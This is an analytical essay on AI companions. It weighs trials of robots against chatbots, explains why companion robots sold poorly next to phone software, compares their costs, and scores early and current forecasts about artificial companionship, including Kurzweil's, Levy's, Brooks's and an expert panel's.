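| People will become attached to artificial companions (Levy and Turkle) | Supported by trials and by users' reactions to changed models |
| Lonely people will be better off (Levy) | Supported immediately after a conversation; little support from trials of companion chatbots lasting two to four weeks; still open for severely lonely people |
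| People will go on loving other people (Levy) | Not contradicted, but no study has lasted long enough to test it |
| People will settle for less from one another (Turkle) | Untested; some heavy users see less of other people, but the cause is unclear |
| Some users will become emotionally dependent (Bickmore and Picard) | Supported for a minority of unknown size |

Turkle's main prediction is the hardest to test because it concerns what people expect from each other. Researchers have counted hours spent with friends and asked people how lonely they feel, but someone could see their friends as often as before and still expect less patience or understanding from them. Measuring that would mean asking the same people about their friendships for many years, preferably starting before they first confide in a chatbot, which many young people have already done.

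## Why software spread before companion robots

By 2026, many more people confided in chatbots than owned a companion robot. Researchers have given people the same program as a robot in the room and as a character on a screen or a voice from a speaker, and most of their results favour the robot. This suggests that a body does add something to a companion, and that the slow sales of robots have another explanation.

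### Robots in the room and characters on a screen

*Embodiment in Socially Interactive Robots* (2019), a review by Eric Deng, Bilge Mutlu and Maja Matarić, covers 65 such experiments. It sorts them by what people thought of the machine and how well they performed a task with it. Sixty-three per cent of the experiments wholly favoured the robot, and another 15 per cent mostly favoured it. Only 6 per cent wholly or mostly favoured the version without a physical body. In one experiment, people obeyed a robot's request to throw books in the rubbish more often when it was in the room than when they saw it on a screen.

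Whether a machine is in the same room seems to affect people's responses more than whether it looks like a robot. *The benefit of being physically present* (Li, 2015) surveyed similar work and found that people responded no differently to a robot than to an animated character when both appeared on a screen.

Most of these experiments were short laboratory sessions, so they show how people respond to a robot but not whether people would keep using one. Deng and his co-authors thought the advantage of having a body depended on the task. They expected a body to help a home companion, because people need to feel a bond with it, but thought a program without one should be enough when people have to reveal personal information, which is much of what people do with software companions.

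### The same language model in two forms

The experiments in that review are older than today's language models. *LLM-Powered Socially Assistive Robot-Delivered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Exercises* (Kian, Zong and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the first home trials to put the same model in a robot and a chatbot. For 15 days, 38 university students did exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to notice and challenge unhelpful thoughts. One group used Blossom, a small crochet-covered robot that spoke its replies, tilted its head and seemed to breathe. Another group read the chatbot's replies on a screen, and a third filled in ordinary worksheets. All three groups typed their answers. The exercises were compulsory for the first eight days and optional for the last seven.

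| Measure | Robot | Chatbot | Worksheets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students who finished | 14 | 12 | 12 |
| Distress score at the start (higher is worse) | 67 | 54 | 64 |
| Change in distress after 15 days | down 9 points | no significant change | down 18 points |
| Compulsory days on which a session significantly reduced anxiety | 5 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Optional days on which students used it | 2.1 of 7 | 3.7 of 7 | 1.1 of 7 |

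The robot appears to have helped more than the chatbot, but the groups were small, and the chatbot users began with less distress, so they had less room to improve. When the researchers adjusted for each student's anxiety before a session, the robot and the chatbot reduced anxiety by almost the same amount. The worksheets, which could not hold a conversation, produced the largest fall in distress over the trial.

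The optional week is the most relevant part of the trial for a market forecast, because students were free to stop. They used the chatbot on more days than the robot that week, although the difference was not statistically significant. The trial therefore provides no evidence that a physical body makes people more likely to continue.

The robot did change what students talked about. In *Engagement and Disclosures in LLM-Powered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Exercises*, Kian, Zong and colleagues (2025) analysed transcripts from 26 students, who were apparently the robot and chatbot groups of the same trial. From the first day to the last, the share of replies that disclosed intimate opinions or feelings rose from 27 to 42 per cent with the robot and fell from 20 to 12 per cent with the chatbot. This is evidence against the view that a body is unnecessary for personal conversation, though 26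 people are too few to settle the question.

Other recent experiments have had mixed results. *Social Robotics for Disabled Students* (Markelius, Doğan and colleagues, 2026) compared the humanoid robot Pepper with an Amazon Echo Dot, a small smart speaker. Both ran the same program, which combined scripted lines with replies from the language model GPT-4. Thirty-one disabled students at Cambridge used both in a single session. They found Pepper more understanding, by about one point on a five-point scale, and more sociable, but also more disturbing. It made their tasks no easier. By the end, the students were more apprehensive about such robots than before and thought one would be less useful to them. Some of Pepper's advantage may have come from its voice, since one student called the speaker's voice jarring and monotonous.

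In *Exploring the Effect of Robotic Embodiment and Empathetic Tone of LLMs* (Darwesh, Singh and colleagues, 2025), 60 people talked to either the robot Pepper or a voice chatbot about a fictional woman who needed help. Both machines used GPT-4o. People who talked to Pepper offered no more hours of volunteering than those who talked to the chatbot, and they did not like or trust the machine more. With 15 people in each of the four groups, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

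Putting a good model in a robot can also make it worse to talk to. In a pilot study reported in *Botson* (Abu-raddaha, Bellaire and colleagues, 2026), six people solved a crossword with help from ChatGPT's voice mode and from a cheap robot running the same model. They rated ChatGPT 4.3 out of 5 for helpfulness and the robot 2.8. Half of them found the robot more fun, but participants had to press a button to start talking to it, and its voice sounded mechanical. Six people are too few to support a general conclusion, but their complaints show how much a robot's builder has to get right besides the model.

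### How the setting can flatter a robot

*Examining the Potential of Social Robots to Increase Adherence in Internet-based CBT* (Konijn, Peeper and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments that show how easily the setting can affect a comparison between robots and software. None of the machines used a language model. In the first experiment, 39 students did therapy exercises with a robot, an animated character or plain text. Those with the robot reported practising much more between sessions, scoring 5.1 out of 6 on one exercise, compared with 3.1 for the character and 1.8 for the text. But they had travelled to meet the robot, while the others could take part from home, and the journey may have made them take the sessions more seriously.

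In the second experiment, all 22 students came to the laboratory, and the amount they practised no longer differed significantly between those with the robot and those with the character. Everyone with the robot finished all three sessions, while two of the ten students with the character dropped out. The robot may still have encouraged attendance, but two dropouts are very little evidence.

Research on older people suggests that a machine's body and its conversation appeal to them separately. *Autonomous conversational agents for loneliness, social isolation, depression, and anxiety* (Satake, Costello and colleagues, 2026) combined studies of people without dementia. Loneliness fell by about 0.48 standard deviations with robots and 0.27 with voice assistants, chatbots and on-screen characters. Only four of the studies used robots, and the true effect for robots could be anywhere from almost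 nothing to twice the estimate. The comparison also relied on scores from before and after use, so something other than the machines may have caused some of the improvement.

*Digital bridges to social connection*, another analysis that combined trials, found that robotic pets reduced loneliness but conversational robots did not, though it included only two trials of each type. The result fits the Australian trial of Paro, the robot seal, in which a plush toy gave residents much of the same benefit. A phone can provide conversation but not something soft to hold, so it competes less with robotic pets than with talking robots.

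Being in the room with a robot often makes people like it more and sometimes makes them more open with it, so the slow sales of companion robots need another explanation.

### Two accounts of the failures

Guy Hoffman, who had worked on social robots for more than 15 years, wrote *Anki, Jibo, and Kuri* for IEEE Spectrum after Anki closed in 2019. He listed his colleagues' explanations for why social robots had failed: the technology was not ready, companies had promised too much, nobody really needed a social robot, and robots could not compete with voice assistants that had no bodies. Some people had blamed high prices for the failures of Jibo and Kuri, but Anki's robot cost only $250. Hoffman did not think any of this proved that social robots were a bad idea. He had an interest in the answer, since he had co-founded a social robot company that closed after two years, and Jibo's founder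 had supervised his doctorate.

Hoffman's first explanation was that the robots dealt with each request separately. He argued that a thousand separate exchanges do not add up to a relationship. An owner eventually wants to return to yesterday's subject, or to hear the robot connect today's complaint about a boss with last week's. He also thought companies needed writers and designers as much as engineers, and he criticised them for selling robots as isolated products, whereas Amazon's Echo speaker gave people access to many services.

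Bartneck (2020), in *Why do all social robots fail in the market?*, put more weight on competition. While Jibo's buyers waited for their $899 robot, Amazon and Google put voice assistants in cheap speakers. Bartneck asked why anyone would buy a Jibo if their phone could do everything it did. He interviewed Robert Cheek, a robotics analyst at Hyundai, who said that a $99 speaker could take pictures, monitor the home and talk as Jibo did, but without motors.

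Jibo was also hard to improve because it had few owners. Its makers hoped that outside developers would write new functions for it, as they did for Amazon's Echo speakers. But a developer could reach an estimated 20 million Echos with the same effort, so few had reason to choose Jibo. Amro Najjar, another of Bartneck's interviewees, blamed people's expectations. People assume a humanlike robot can hear and understand them as a person would, and are disappointed when it cannot.

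### Testing the explanations after language models

Both accounts came out before language models could hold a long conversation. Companies have since changed one of the supposed causes of failure, so the explanations can be tested against what happened next.

| Explanation for slow sales | What it predicts for robots with language models |
|---|---|
| Robots could not converse well | Sales and long-term use rise sharply |
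| They cost too much | Cheap robots sell, while expensive ones still fail |
| They did nothing useful | Robots for chores sell, while companions still fail |
| Smart speakers took their place | People use speakers for company instead |
| Phones are private and always at hand | Most people stay with phones, and small portable robots do better than large ones |

Poor conversation was an obstacle for companion robots, but removing it was not enough. Moxie's maker added language models and still closed in 2024. Participants in London and Osaka who discussed a companion robot that used a language model still worried about delays, awkward turn-taking and shallow conversation, according to *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness*. A language model composes the reply, but the robot also has to recognize what was said and detect when the speaker has finished. Kian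 and colleagues had their students type partly because all seven free speech-recognition programs they tried did poorly with the range of accents at their university.

The strongest evidence that conversation did matter comes from China. In Xinhua's *AI "pets" for China's lonely carve out market of their own* (2026), makers reported selling more than 300,000 Fuzozos, palm-sized talking toys, and more than 100,000 Loonas, robotic pets that follow their owners around the home. Online sales of AI toys reached 850 million yuan (about $125 million) in the first half of 2026, nearly three times as much as a year earlier. These figures count purchases, and many buyers have not owned their toys long enough for the novelty to wear off.

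The same sales also support the price explanation, because these robots are much cheaper than Jibo was. A high price limits how many people buy a robot, but the number of buyers alone does not determine whether a company survives. Anki sold 1.5 million cheap robots and still ran out of money, while Lovot has stayed on the market at roughly ¥600,000.

Robot vacuum cleaners sell in the tens of millions, which fits the idea that household robots need a practical use. But some people will pay for company alone, since they buy Fuzozo and Lovot, which do no chores. Usefulness may matter more as a way of getting a machine into somebody's life. Most people who use AI for company use ChatGPT, which they can also use for work or homework, so they did not have to decide in advance that they wanted an artificial companion. Jibo's buyers had to make that decision before spending $899 on the robot.

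The phone explanation fits the evidence best. In Elon University's survey, most companion users generally used a phone, and most typed. Typing lets someone discuss their marriage while their spouse is in the next room, and Kian and colleagues had students type partly for privacy. People can also use a phone on the bus or in bed at night. Jibo's later owner, NTT Disruption, began work on a phone version because, as its manager Tomas Concha told Bartneck, people cannot always have the robot with them.

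Some of the robots that sell are closer to a phone in this respect. Owners can clip a Fuzozo to a bag and take it out. Most people start with software because it is convenient, but a few go on to buy a robot. Chen Yuechong, whom Xinhua interviewed, tried several chatbots before deciding that she wanted something physically present. She now has three Fuzozos, with a wooden bed beside her own.

### Why language came before movement

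Software also had a head start because text is much easier to collect than records of physical action. Language models can learn from the emails, novels and forum posts that people have already written. Picking up a mug leaves no record of how each joint moved or how hard the person gripped, and a video would show the movement but not the force.

Language models have had far more training data than robots. In 2024 Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At three-quarters of a word per token, a person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need about 85,000 years to read them all. In 2023, researchers from 34 robotics laboratories pooled their data in a collection called Open X-Embodiment, which contained about a million recordings of robots performing tasks. If each lasted half a minute, the collection would run for less than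 a year.

Reading time and running time are not equivalent measures of information, and companies have recorded much more robot data since. But a recording of one robot's arm may be of limited use to a robot with a different arm, while the same text can train a model for a phone, a speaker or a humanoid.

This shortage explains why a companion robot could not justify its price by also washing the dishes. It does not explain the failure of Jibo, which had no hands and did not need to grasp anything. A maker could give a robot good conversation much more easily than useful hands, but a phone already offered conversation.

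The shortage of training data matters more for household humanoids such as NEO. When an operator controls one remotely, the company can record the robot's movements and sensor readings, which can help train it to work alone. But the company must first build the robot, then pay an operator for each hour of data. Companies that trained language models could start with text that people had already written for other reasons.

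### Why new models reach phones first

When a company improves a language model, it installs the new version on its servers, so people can use it the next time they send a message, even on a phone that is several years old. ChatGPT went from no users to about 800 million a week in under three years because nearly all of them already had a device they could use it on.

A robot maker has to build and deliver a machine for every new household. The need for hardware limits even research. Kian and colleagues could not recruit many more students for their trial, largely because they had only 15 robots, each costing about $450 in parts. In the British trial of warmer and colder chatbots, by contrast, more than 2,000 people took part from their own devices.

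Robots can also benefit from better models on a server. In 2024, ElliQ's maker added a language model to robots already in people's homes. This is close to Gates's idea of moving a robot's hardest computing to another machine. But a new model cannot give an old robot a better microphone, longer battery life or an extra arm. And once the model is on a server, the company that runs it can offer the same conversation on a phone without selling a robot.

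A large audience also helps software improve. Xiaoice reused replies from its own earlier conversations, so each new user could add to the replies it could draw on. A robot in a few thousand homes produces far fewer conversations and earns less money to spend on improvements.

### What a companion costs over two years

The table compares two-year costs for one person who already owns a phone, using published prices before tax. For ChatGPT and Character.AI, these are the subscription prices from when their paid plans launched in 2023.

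| Companion | Initial price | Monthly fee | Total over two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free chatbot on a phone | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Character.AI, paid plan | $0 | $9.99 | $240 |
| ChatGPT Plus | $0 | $20 | $480 |
| Loona, in China | about $440 | none included | about $440 |
| ElliQ | about $250 | about $30 | about $970 |
| Aibo, at its 2018 American price | $2,900, with three years of service | $0 | $2,900 |
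| NEO, rented | $0 | $499 | $11,976 |

The cheapest robots now cost about the same as a paid chatbot. Loona, at about 3,000 yuan, costs slightly less than two years of ChatGPT Plus if it needs no repairs or paid extras. The larger difference is how much people must spend before they know whether they like the product. Someone who tires of a free chatbot has spent nothing, and a subscriber can cancel after one month, but an Aibo buyer has already paid for three years.

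The novelty effect could make a robot expensive for its owner. Someone who bought a Jibo for $899 and used it for about 50 days, the average for the robot in Kidd and Breazeal's weight-loss study, would have paid almost $18 per day of use.

Robot makers have to pay for motors, batteries, assembly and shipping before they sell anything, then deal with returns and repairs. They cannot easily avoid these costs. Frédéric Kaplan, who had worked on AIBO at Sony, told Bartneck in an interview that computers and cameras had become much cheaper, largely because of smartphones, but good motors had not, because manufacturers did not yet make enough of them.

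Chatbots also cost money to run, because each reply uses computing time. AI companies have relied on investors and paying customers to support free users. If companies charged everyone, the price gap between chatbots and robots would narrow, but they could still let people try a chatbot for an evening at very little cost, which no robot maker can do with a robot.

### Smart speakers and AI wearables

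Smart speakers and AI wearables help separate the effects of movement from those of hardware in general, because people have to buy a device but the device doesn't need many motors. If movement were the only obstacle to companion robots, people should have taken to these devices as companions.

Smart speakers sold much better than robots. In Robohub's *Why are some social robots selling well* (2016), Frank Tobe reported that Amazon had sold more than four million Echos, while SoftBank had sold slightly more than 7,000 Pepper robots to consumers and businesses. The Echo cost $179 and Google's rival speaker $129. Tobe suggested that people might care more about price and conversation than about whether a machine could move.

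The comparison supports Tobe's point about price more than the one about conversation. The Echo of 2016 also handled most requests separately, and people used it to play music, set timers and control lights. It succeeded as a cheap, useful device, so it is better evidence for practical value than for companionship.

Speakers with language models provide a better test, and so far they have not become popular companions. Almost nobody in Elon University's survey group usually talked to AI on anything other than a phone or computer. The survey may have missed some speaker owners who don't think of Alexa as a language model. Still, the result suggests that being cheap and in the home is not enough to make a device a popular companion. A speaker stays in one room, where everyone can hear the conversation.

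AI wearables can go wherever their owners go, but they have had mixed results. In 2024 the American company Humane released the Ai Pin, a small computer that attached to clothing, for $699 plus $24 a month. It was meant to do much of what a phone did, but did it less well. Humane shut down the service in February 2025, less than a year after the first deliveries.

Friend, a pendant that listens to its wearer's day and sends comments to their phone, is a more direct test because its maker sells it purely as a companion. It has no moving parts and launched at $129. Its founder said that only about 3,000 had been sold by the autumn of 2025. The smart glasses that Meta makes with Ray-Ban sold far more, about two million pairs between October 2023 and early 2025. They take photographs, play music and look like ordinary glasses, so people have reasons to wear them even if they never talk to the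 AI.

Sales of these devices suggest that motors are only part of the problem. Any new device has to offer something that a phone does not, and conversation alone rarely seems to be enough. A device that moves has to offer even more, because movement makes it more expensive and harder to carry.

### Whether the obstacle is temporary

Hoffman expected social robots to recover. In IEEE Spectrum, he compared Jibo, Kuri and Anki's Cozmo with the Newton, a handheld computer that Apple launched in 1993 and abandoned in 1998. The Newton was expensive and could not read handwriting reliably, but Palm soon sold very similar devices successfully, and smartphones followed. An early failure therefore does not prove that there is no market. But Hoffman chose a product whose successors succeeded, and many failed products have no successful successors. Unlike the Newton, social robots also had to compete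 with free software on a device that nearly everyone already carried.

Some of the obstacles he and Bartneck described are already shrinking. Language models can refer to earlier conversations, and companies in China now sell talking robots for a few hundred dollars. Motors may become cheaper too, since robot vacuum cleaners show that household machines with moving parts can become cheap when factories make millions of them. Liao (2026), in *China's robot vacuum makers race ahead as innovation cycle outpaces smartphones*, reports intense competition among service robot makers but finds that humanoids have not yet reached meaningful economies of scale. Small companion robots can use simpler motors than humanoids, so their prices are likely to fall sooner.

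The phone's advantages look more lasting. A better language model makes a robot more attractive, but it also improves the chatbot on its owner's phone. Cheaper motors will not make a robot easier to take to work or more private to talk to. Sales of companion robots can therefore grow quickly while most people still use software for company. Makers have the best chance with robots that offer what a phone cannot, such as a warm body to hold or a pet that comes to the door.

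Household humanoids could change this, though nobody knows when they will do chores reliably. He Jiabin, who runs the company that makes the furry robot Ropet, told Xinhua that companionship products can start with a narrower range of tasks than household robots, which have to cope with unpredictable homes. Companions are easier to build, but people could buy a robot that does the laundry without wanting to pay for company. They might start talking to it anyway, much as people who first used ChatGPT for work later began to confide in it.

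## Scoring the early forecasts and reading today's

Most early forecasters were right about one part of a prediction and wrong about another. South Korea's ministry correctly expected household machines to get much of their software over the internet, as today's talking robots do, but wrongly expected a robot in every home by 2020. Scoring the whole forecast as right or wrong would leave out one of those results.

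### Five parts of a forecast

A scorer can judge a loose forecast more easily by splitting it into five parts. The behaviour is what people will do, such as confiding in a machine, and the form factor is the kind of machine they will do it with. The date is when this will happen, the quantity is how many people or machines it will involve, and the consequence is how it will affect the people concerned. Each part needs a resolution criterion, an observable fact that decides whether that part came true.

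David Levy forecast that in the foreseeable future "significant numbers" of people like Anthony, the student who preferred computers to girlfriends, would fall in love with software companions. The forecast specifies a behaviour (falling in love) and a form factor (software), but a scorer has to choose a threshold for "significant numbers", such as 1 per cent of adults in a large country, and a way to measure it. Rainie and Husser found that about 2 per cent of American internet users had used AI for romantic chat. The forecast has passed that threshold if romantic chat counts as love; otherwise, the survey can't be used to score it. Levy gave no date, so the forecast can't be scored as late.

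Survey answers can also be scored in more than one way. In Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’*, 31 per cent of companion users called their chatbot a friend, and another 15 per cent called the relationship "more complicated". A scorer who had not decided beforehand whether to count the second group could raise the total from 31 to 46 per cent by including it.

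| Forecast | Behaviour | Form factor | Date | Quantity | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Federation of Robotics: seven million more personal robots by 2008 | Right: households bought them | Right: mostly vacuum cleaners and toys | Late | 73% of the forecast | None given |
| South Korea: a robot in every home by 2020 | Partly right: people buy robots to clean | Partly right: vacuum cleaners, but few networked companions | Missed | Wrong | None given |
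| Japan Robot Association: sales of ¥8 trillion a year by 2025 | Wrong: factories, not homes, remained the main market | Robots of any kind | Missed | About an eighth of the forecast | None given |
| Japan's government: a general-purpose robot in an ordinary home in 2025 | Wrong so far | Wrong so far: still in the laboratory | Missed | None given | None given |
| Gates: robots will spread as PCs did | Right about practical jobs | Mostly right: few look human | None of his own | "Every home" not reached | Help and company for old people: limited so far |
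| Kurzweil: relationships with automated personalities starting by 2019 | Right | Left open | Right on a lenient reading | None: "starting to" | None given |
| Levy: marriage to robots by about 2050 | Not yet due | Not yet due | Not yet due | Not yet due | Lonely people better off: mixed evidence |
| Levy: love for software companions | Right for some users | Right | None given | Undecided: "significant numbers" | None given |
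| Wilks: a personal Companion on the internet | Right for some users | Right: he thought the body mattered little | "Soon" | Wrong so far: most people | Coping with too much information: untested |
| Turkle: people will accept machine companions and settle for less from each other | Right for some users | Partly right: software came before robots | None given | None given | Untested |

The forecasters did best at predicting behaviour, which is also the easiest part to get right. With billions of people in the world, some were almost certain to grow fond of a machine. The forecasters did worst at predicting quantities. The Federation came closest on these, with a forecast that looked only four years ahead and covered products people were already buying.

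Wilks's forecasts were most accurate about form factor and less accurate about who the first users would be. He expected old people and children to need Companions before anyone else, but Americans over 65 are the adults least likely to use AI for company or advice.

Levy's best-known forecast is for a date 24 years away, so it can't be judged yet. He also reportedly expected robots to have the full range of human emotions by 2025. That date has passed, but scientists have no agreed test for whether a machine has emotions, so nobody can show whether he was right.

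### Kurzweil's predictions for 2019

In 2020, 34 volunteers graded the predictions for 2019 in Kurzweil's 1999 book. An organiser had split the predictions into 105 statements, which each volunteer received in random order and marked from 1 for true to 5 for false, with 3 for "cannot decide". Volunteers had to judge each statement against the world as it was in 2019, leaving out the effects of the pandemic, and ignore how specific or trivial it was. Twenty-four of them graded the whole list, and the group gave 3,078 grades in total.

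About half of the grades were "false", 15 per cent were "weakly false", and 24 per cent were "true" or "weakly true". Kurzweil had done better over ten years. An earlier exercise found that about as many of his predictions for 2009 were right as wrong.

The graders agreed perfectly on five statements, all about virtual reality and lifelike remote presence, and marked all five false. In one, Kurzweil predicted that technology for simulating touch would be popular for sexual encounters with human or "simulated partners". By 2019 people had begun to form relationships with characters such as Replika, but they did so through text on a phone. Kurzweil was therefore right about a behaviour only when he left open what form the technology would take.

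The five statements also show a weakness of giving every statement equal weight. All five assumed that convincing virtual reality would be widespread, so one mistake counted against Kurzweil five times. Equal weighting can also inflate a forecaster's score, because easy predictions count as much as hard ones. The statement with the best average grade, 1.3, was that the human underclass would still be an issue. The second best, at 1.4, was a far more impressive prediction for 1999, that people would use strong encryption while databases recorded almost every move they made.

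The graders disagreed over vaguely worded predictions, most of all over a claim that computing was "everywhere", so that a student without a computer was "rarely an issue". They were also self-selected volunteers, and they did not grade anyone else's predictions from 1999. Their results show that Kurzweil was usually wrong about 2019, but not whether he did worse than other people would have done over twenty years.

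### Wrong or late

If relationships with artificial companions count as having started only once a few per cent of adults use them, Kurzweil's forecast would probably fail in 2019 and pass in 2026. Whether it was wrong or late depends partly on why use grew between those years.

His predictions about remote work and teaching show the difference. He expected most meetings, and most contact between teachers and students, to take place remotely. The graders judged this against conditions in 2019, when it was false. It became true for a time in many places a year later, but the cause was a pandemic that had nothing to do with his reasoning, so calling the forecast one year late would give it too much credit.

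His forecast about companions held up better. He reasoned from growing computing power, and he was partly right, because language models did need a great deal of it. They also needed a huge collection of human writing and a good way to learn from it, and his argument about processing speed covered neither. By the stricter standard, his date was about seven years too early, an error of roughly a third of the original twenty-year span.

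Extending deadlines after the fact is risky because many predictions, such as that people will fall in love with software, stay true once they have come true. A forecaster's score will therefore rise with every extension, whatever the quality of the forecasts. A fairer rule would set the extension in advance. If Kurzweil was always ten years early, most of his claims for 2019 should be true in 2029. If he expected everything to happen twice as fast as it does, they should come true around 2039.

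How much a late forecast matters depends on its use. A company that built robots for the Korean market of 2020 needed customers then to pay its staff, so a forecast that came true in 2035 would be as bad for it as a wrong one. Timing hardly matters for Bickmore and Picard's warning that people might become dependent on a program they trusted, which was useful whether such programs arrived in 2010 or 2022.

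### Hindsight, interests and famous forecasts

Anyone scoring these forecasts today already knows that phones became the dominant device. That makes Wilks's remark that a Companion could run on a phone look like foresight, and his favourite design, a warm and furry handbag, look silly. If talking handbags had sold by the million, people would quote his handbag design instead. One way to reduce this bias is to have several people write the criteria before they look up the results, and then grade separately.

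Several of the forecasters also had something to sell or fund. Gates was promoting robotics software, the Japan Robot Association wanted government support, and Wilks was running a European research project. Such interests can push forecasts upwards, but they cannot explain all the errors. The Federation, a trade body, had the same reason to exaggerate, yet its forecast was only about 37 per cent too high over four years. Japan's forecasters were looking 24 years ahead, at markets that barely existed.

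The surviving forecasts are not a fair sample of what people thought at the time. Readers are more likely to remember a minister who promised every family a robot, or a scholar who predicted robot weddings, than Komatsu, the reviewer who expected steady sales of vacuum cleaners and fickle demand for robot pets. Sceptics who expected little change also had little reason to publish a book about it. The table can therefore show which kinds of claim failed, but a success rate calculated from it would be a poor estimate of how often people were right.

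### Daily companionship by 2030 and 2040

The best modern forecasts avoid some of these problems because their organisers write down the questions, dates and criteria first. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 339 experts from universities, companies and policy organisations for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. It also collects forecasts from members of the public and from superforecasters (people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the first three rounds of answers.

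One question was what share of American adults would say they use AI for companionship at least once a day. The starting point was a July 2025 poll by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, in which 6 per cent said they did so daily and 16 per cent said they had done so at some point.

| Date | Median expert's forecast | Middle half of experts | Average rise per year since the previous row |
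|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 (poll) | 6% | – | – |
| End of 2027 | 10% | 8–15% | 1.6 points |
| End of 2030 | 15% | 11–25% | 1.7 points |
| End of 2040 | 30% | 16–40% | 1.5 points |

The experts' forecast rises from 6 per cent of adults in 2025 to 15 per cent in 2030 and 30 per cent in 2040. This is almost a straight line, with about 1.6 per cent of adults taking up the habit each year for fifteen years. It can look like a boom followed by a slowdown because the growth rate falls from about 20 per cent a year before 2030 (6 × 1.20⁵ is roughly 15) to about 7 per cent a year afterwards.

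The experts based their figures on different comparisons. One pointed to Facebook, which about half of American adults used daily in 2021. Another expected AI companionship to level off at about a quarter of adults, the share that the expert believed went to therapy. Optimists expected loneliness and AI in phones, cars and glasses to increase use, while sceptics thought the novelty would wear off or stigma would hold people back. Members of the public expected 20 per cent by 2040, a third less than the experts.

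### Whether the 2026 surveys can check the forecast

The experts' straight line puts daily AI companionship at about 8 per cent by late 2026. The big American surveys of that year don't show whether it reached that level, because none of them reported how many people use AI for company every day. Rainie and Husser's figures suggest that the share is unlikely to be much above 10 per cent. About 36 per cent of their companion users used chatbots daily for any purpose, and this group made up about 10 per cent of internet users. Anyone who turned to AI for company every day should be in that group.

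The wording of a poll affects these figures more than a year of growth does. Pew found in February 2026 that 4 per cent of adults used chatbots for companionship at all, yet seven months earlier 6 per cent had told AP-NORC that they did so every day. Use is very unlikely to have fallen that far in seven months. AP-NORC let people decide what companionship meant, while Pew listed it among several uses of chatbots, so the two polls probably measured different things.

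The panel's criteria do not make clear which kind of poll should count. The question is about companionship, but the rules also allow polls about "emotional support, social interaction, or simulated relationships". In Pew's survey, 10 per cent of adults used chatbots for emotional support or advice, two and a half times as many as for companionship. The share could therefore appear to double between 2025 and 2027 just because a pollster asked a broader question.

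If no suitable poll exists, the institute will survey at least 1,000 adults itself. If the true share were 8 per cent, a random sample of that size would usually give a result between about 6.3 and 9.7 per cent. That margin is as large as the rise the experts expect in a year, so the survey should distinguish 15 per cent from 6 but not 8 from 9. The institute could remove much of the doubt by repeating AP-NORC's question word for word.

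Other questions in the panel had problems too. Murphy and colleagues dropped one about AI teaching in schools because many participants had misunderstood it. Another asked what percentage of panellists would say in 2030 that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid, and the institute reported the answers as the chance of each scenario. A reader's comment on *Introducing LEAP* pointed out that the two may differ. Someone certain that 30 per cent of panellists would choose "rapid" should answer 30, even if they didn't think the scenario had a 30 per cent chance.

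### The Riemann hypothesis came early

The same panel estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, mathematics problems that each carry a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The median expert's estimate was 10 per cent by the end of 2027, 20 per cent by 2030 and 60 per cent by 2040. In November 2026 AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the six problems still open when the experts answered.

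Forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Zero is perfect, and someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25. If the 2027 question resolves as "yes", the median expert's 10 per cent scores (1 − 0.10)² = 0.81. A quarter of the experts gave 3 per cent or less and would score at least 0.94. The tenth who gave the highest probabilities, about 45 per cent or more, would score 0.31 or less.

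The experts may have been well calibrated despite one bad score, because events given a 10 per cent chance should happen one time in ten. Their reasons can also be checked. A mathematician on the panel wrote that current AI seemed unable to do such creative work "at all". Another panellist's view, that the Riemann hypothesis was especially well suited to exploration with AI, has proved more accurate.

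The official answer could still be "no" for 2027, because the question depends on a report from the Clay Institute, whose rules require at least two years between the publication of a solution and the award of a prize. Several experts gave low odds for that reason. If the institute reports no solution before 2028, those experts will score well on a question about mathematics because they knew the prize rules.

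### Why capability and uptake need separate forecasts

Experts have underestimated what AI will be able to do in some cases but not others. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared forecasts with scores on five tests of AI. The median forecast was about right for two, fairly close for two more, and 20 percentage points too low for the last, a test of cybersecurity skills. These forecasters were predicting only months ahead, on tests with a visible trend, whereas a proof of a famous conjecture comes with little warning.

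A proof also has to succeed only once, but for 15 per cent of American adults to use AI for company every day, about 40 million people have to form a habit. A stronger model may not help much with that. In the British trial of warmer and colder chatbots, the warmer ones increased attachment but lost much of their early appeal within a month. Early success in mathematics is therefore weak evidence that the companionship forecast is too low.

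Software companions could not spread widely until language models could hold an open conversation. An early forecaster would have done better to make two forecasts, one for when machines could converse and one for how many people would then confide in them. Levy's reasoning about software mostly concerned the second, and it has held up better than his dates.

Consequences need a third forecast, and modern panels have made little progress in forecasting them. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that 68 per cent of experts expect AI to make Americans worse at forming meaningful relationships over the next twenty years, as do 67 per cent of the public but only 51 per cent of superforecasters. This forecast is close to Turkle's warning, but adds a date and the share of people who agree. It still lacks a measure of how good people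 are at forming relationships.

### Brooks's dated predictions

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the company that makes the Roomba, is a rare forecaster whose predictions can be followed year by year. On 1 January 2018 he published a list of dated predictions about technology and promised to review it every January until 2050. In his first review, Brooks (2019) explained that "NET 2028" means no earlier than 2028 and "BY 2028" means by that year. Some predictions have both, which gives a window. He leaves the original wording unchanged and colours each date to show whether he was right, too optimistic or too pessimistic.

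| Prediction | Date Brooks gave in 2018 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A conversational agent that keeps long-term context and does not fall into obvious patterns | Laboratory: NET 2023; in use: 2025 | Too optimistic, according to Brooks |
| A robot that can get around almost any American home, including steps and clutter | Laboratory: NET 2026; expensive product: NET 2030; affordable product: NET 2035 | No laboratory demonstration |
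| A robot that gives old people physical help with several tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed | NET 2028 | Brooks has already marked it as right |
| A robot that carries a parcel from the van to inside the front door | Laboratory: NET 2025; in use: NET 2028 | No convincing demonstration; Brooks has marked the 2028 date as right |
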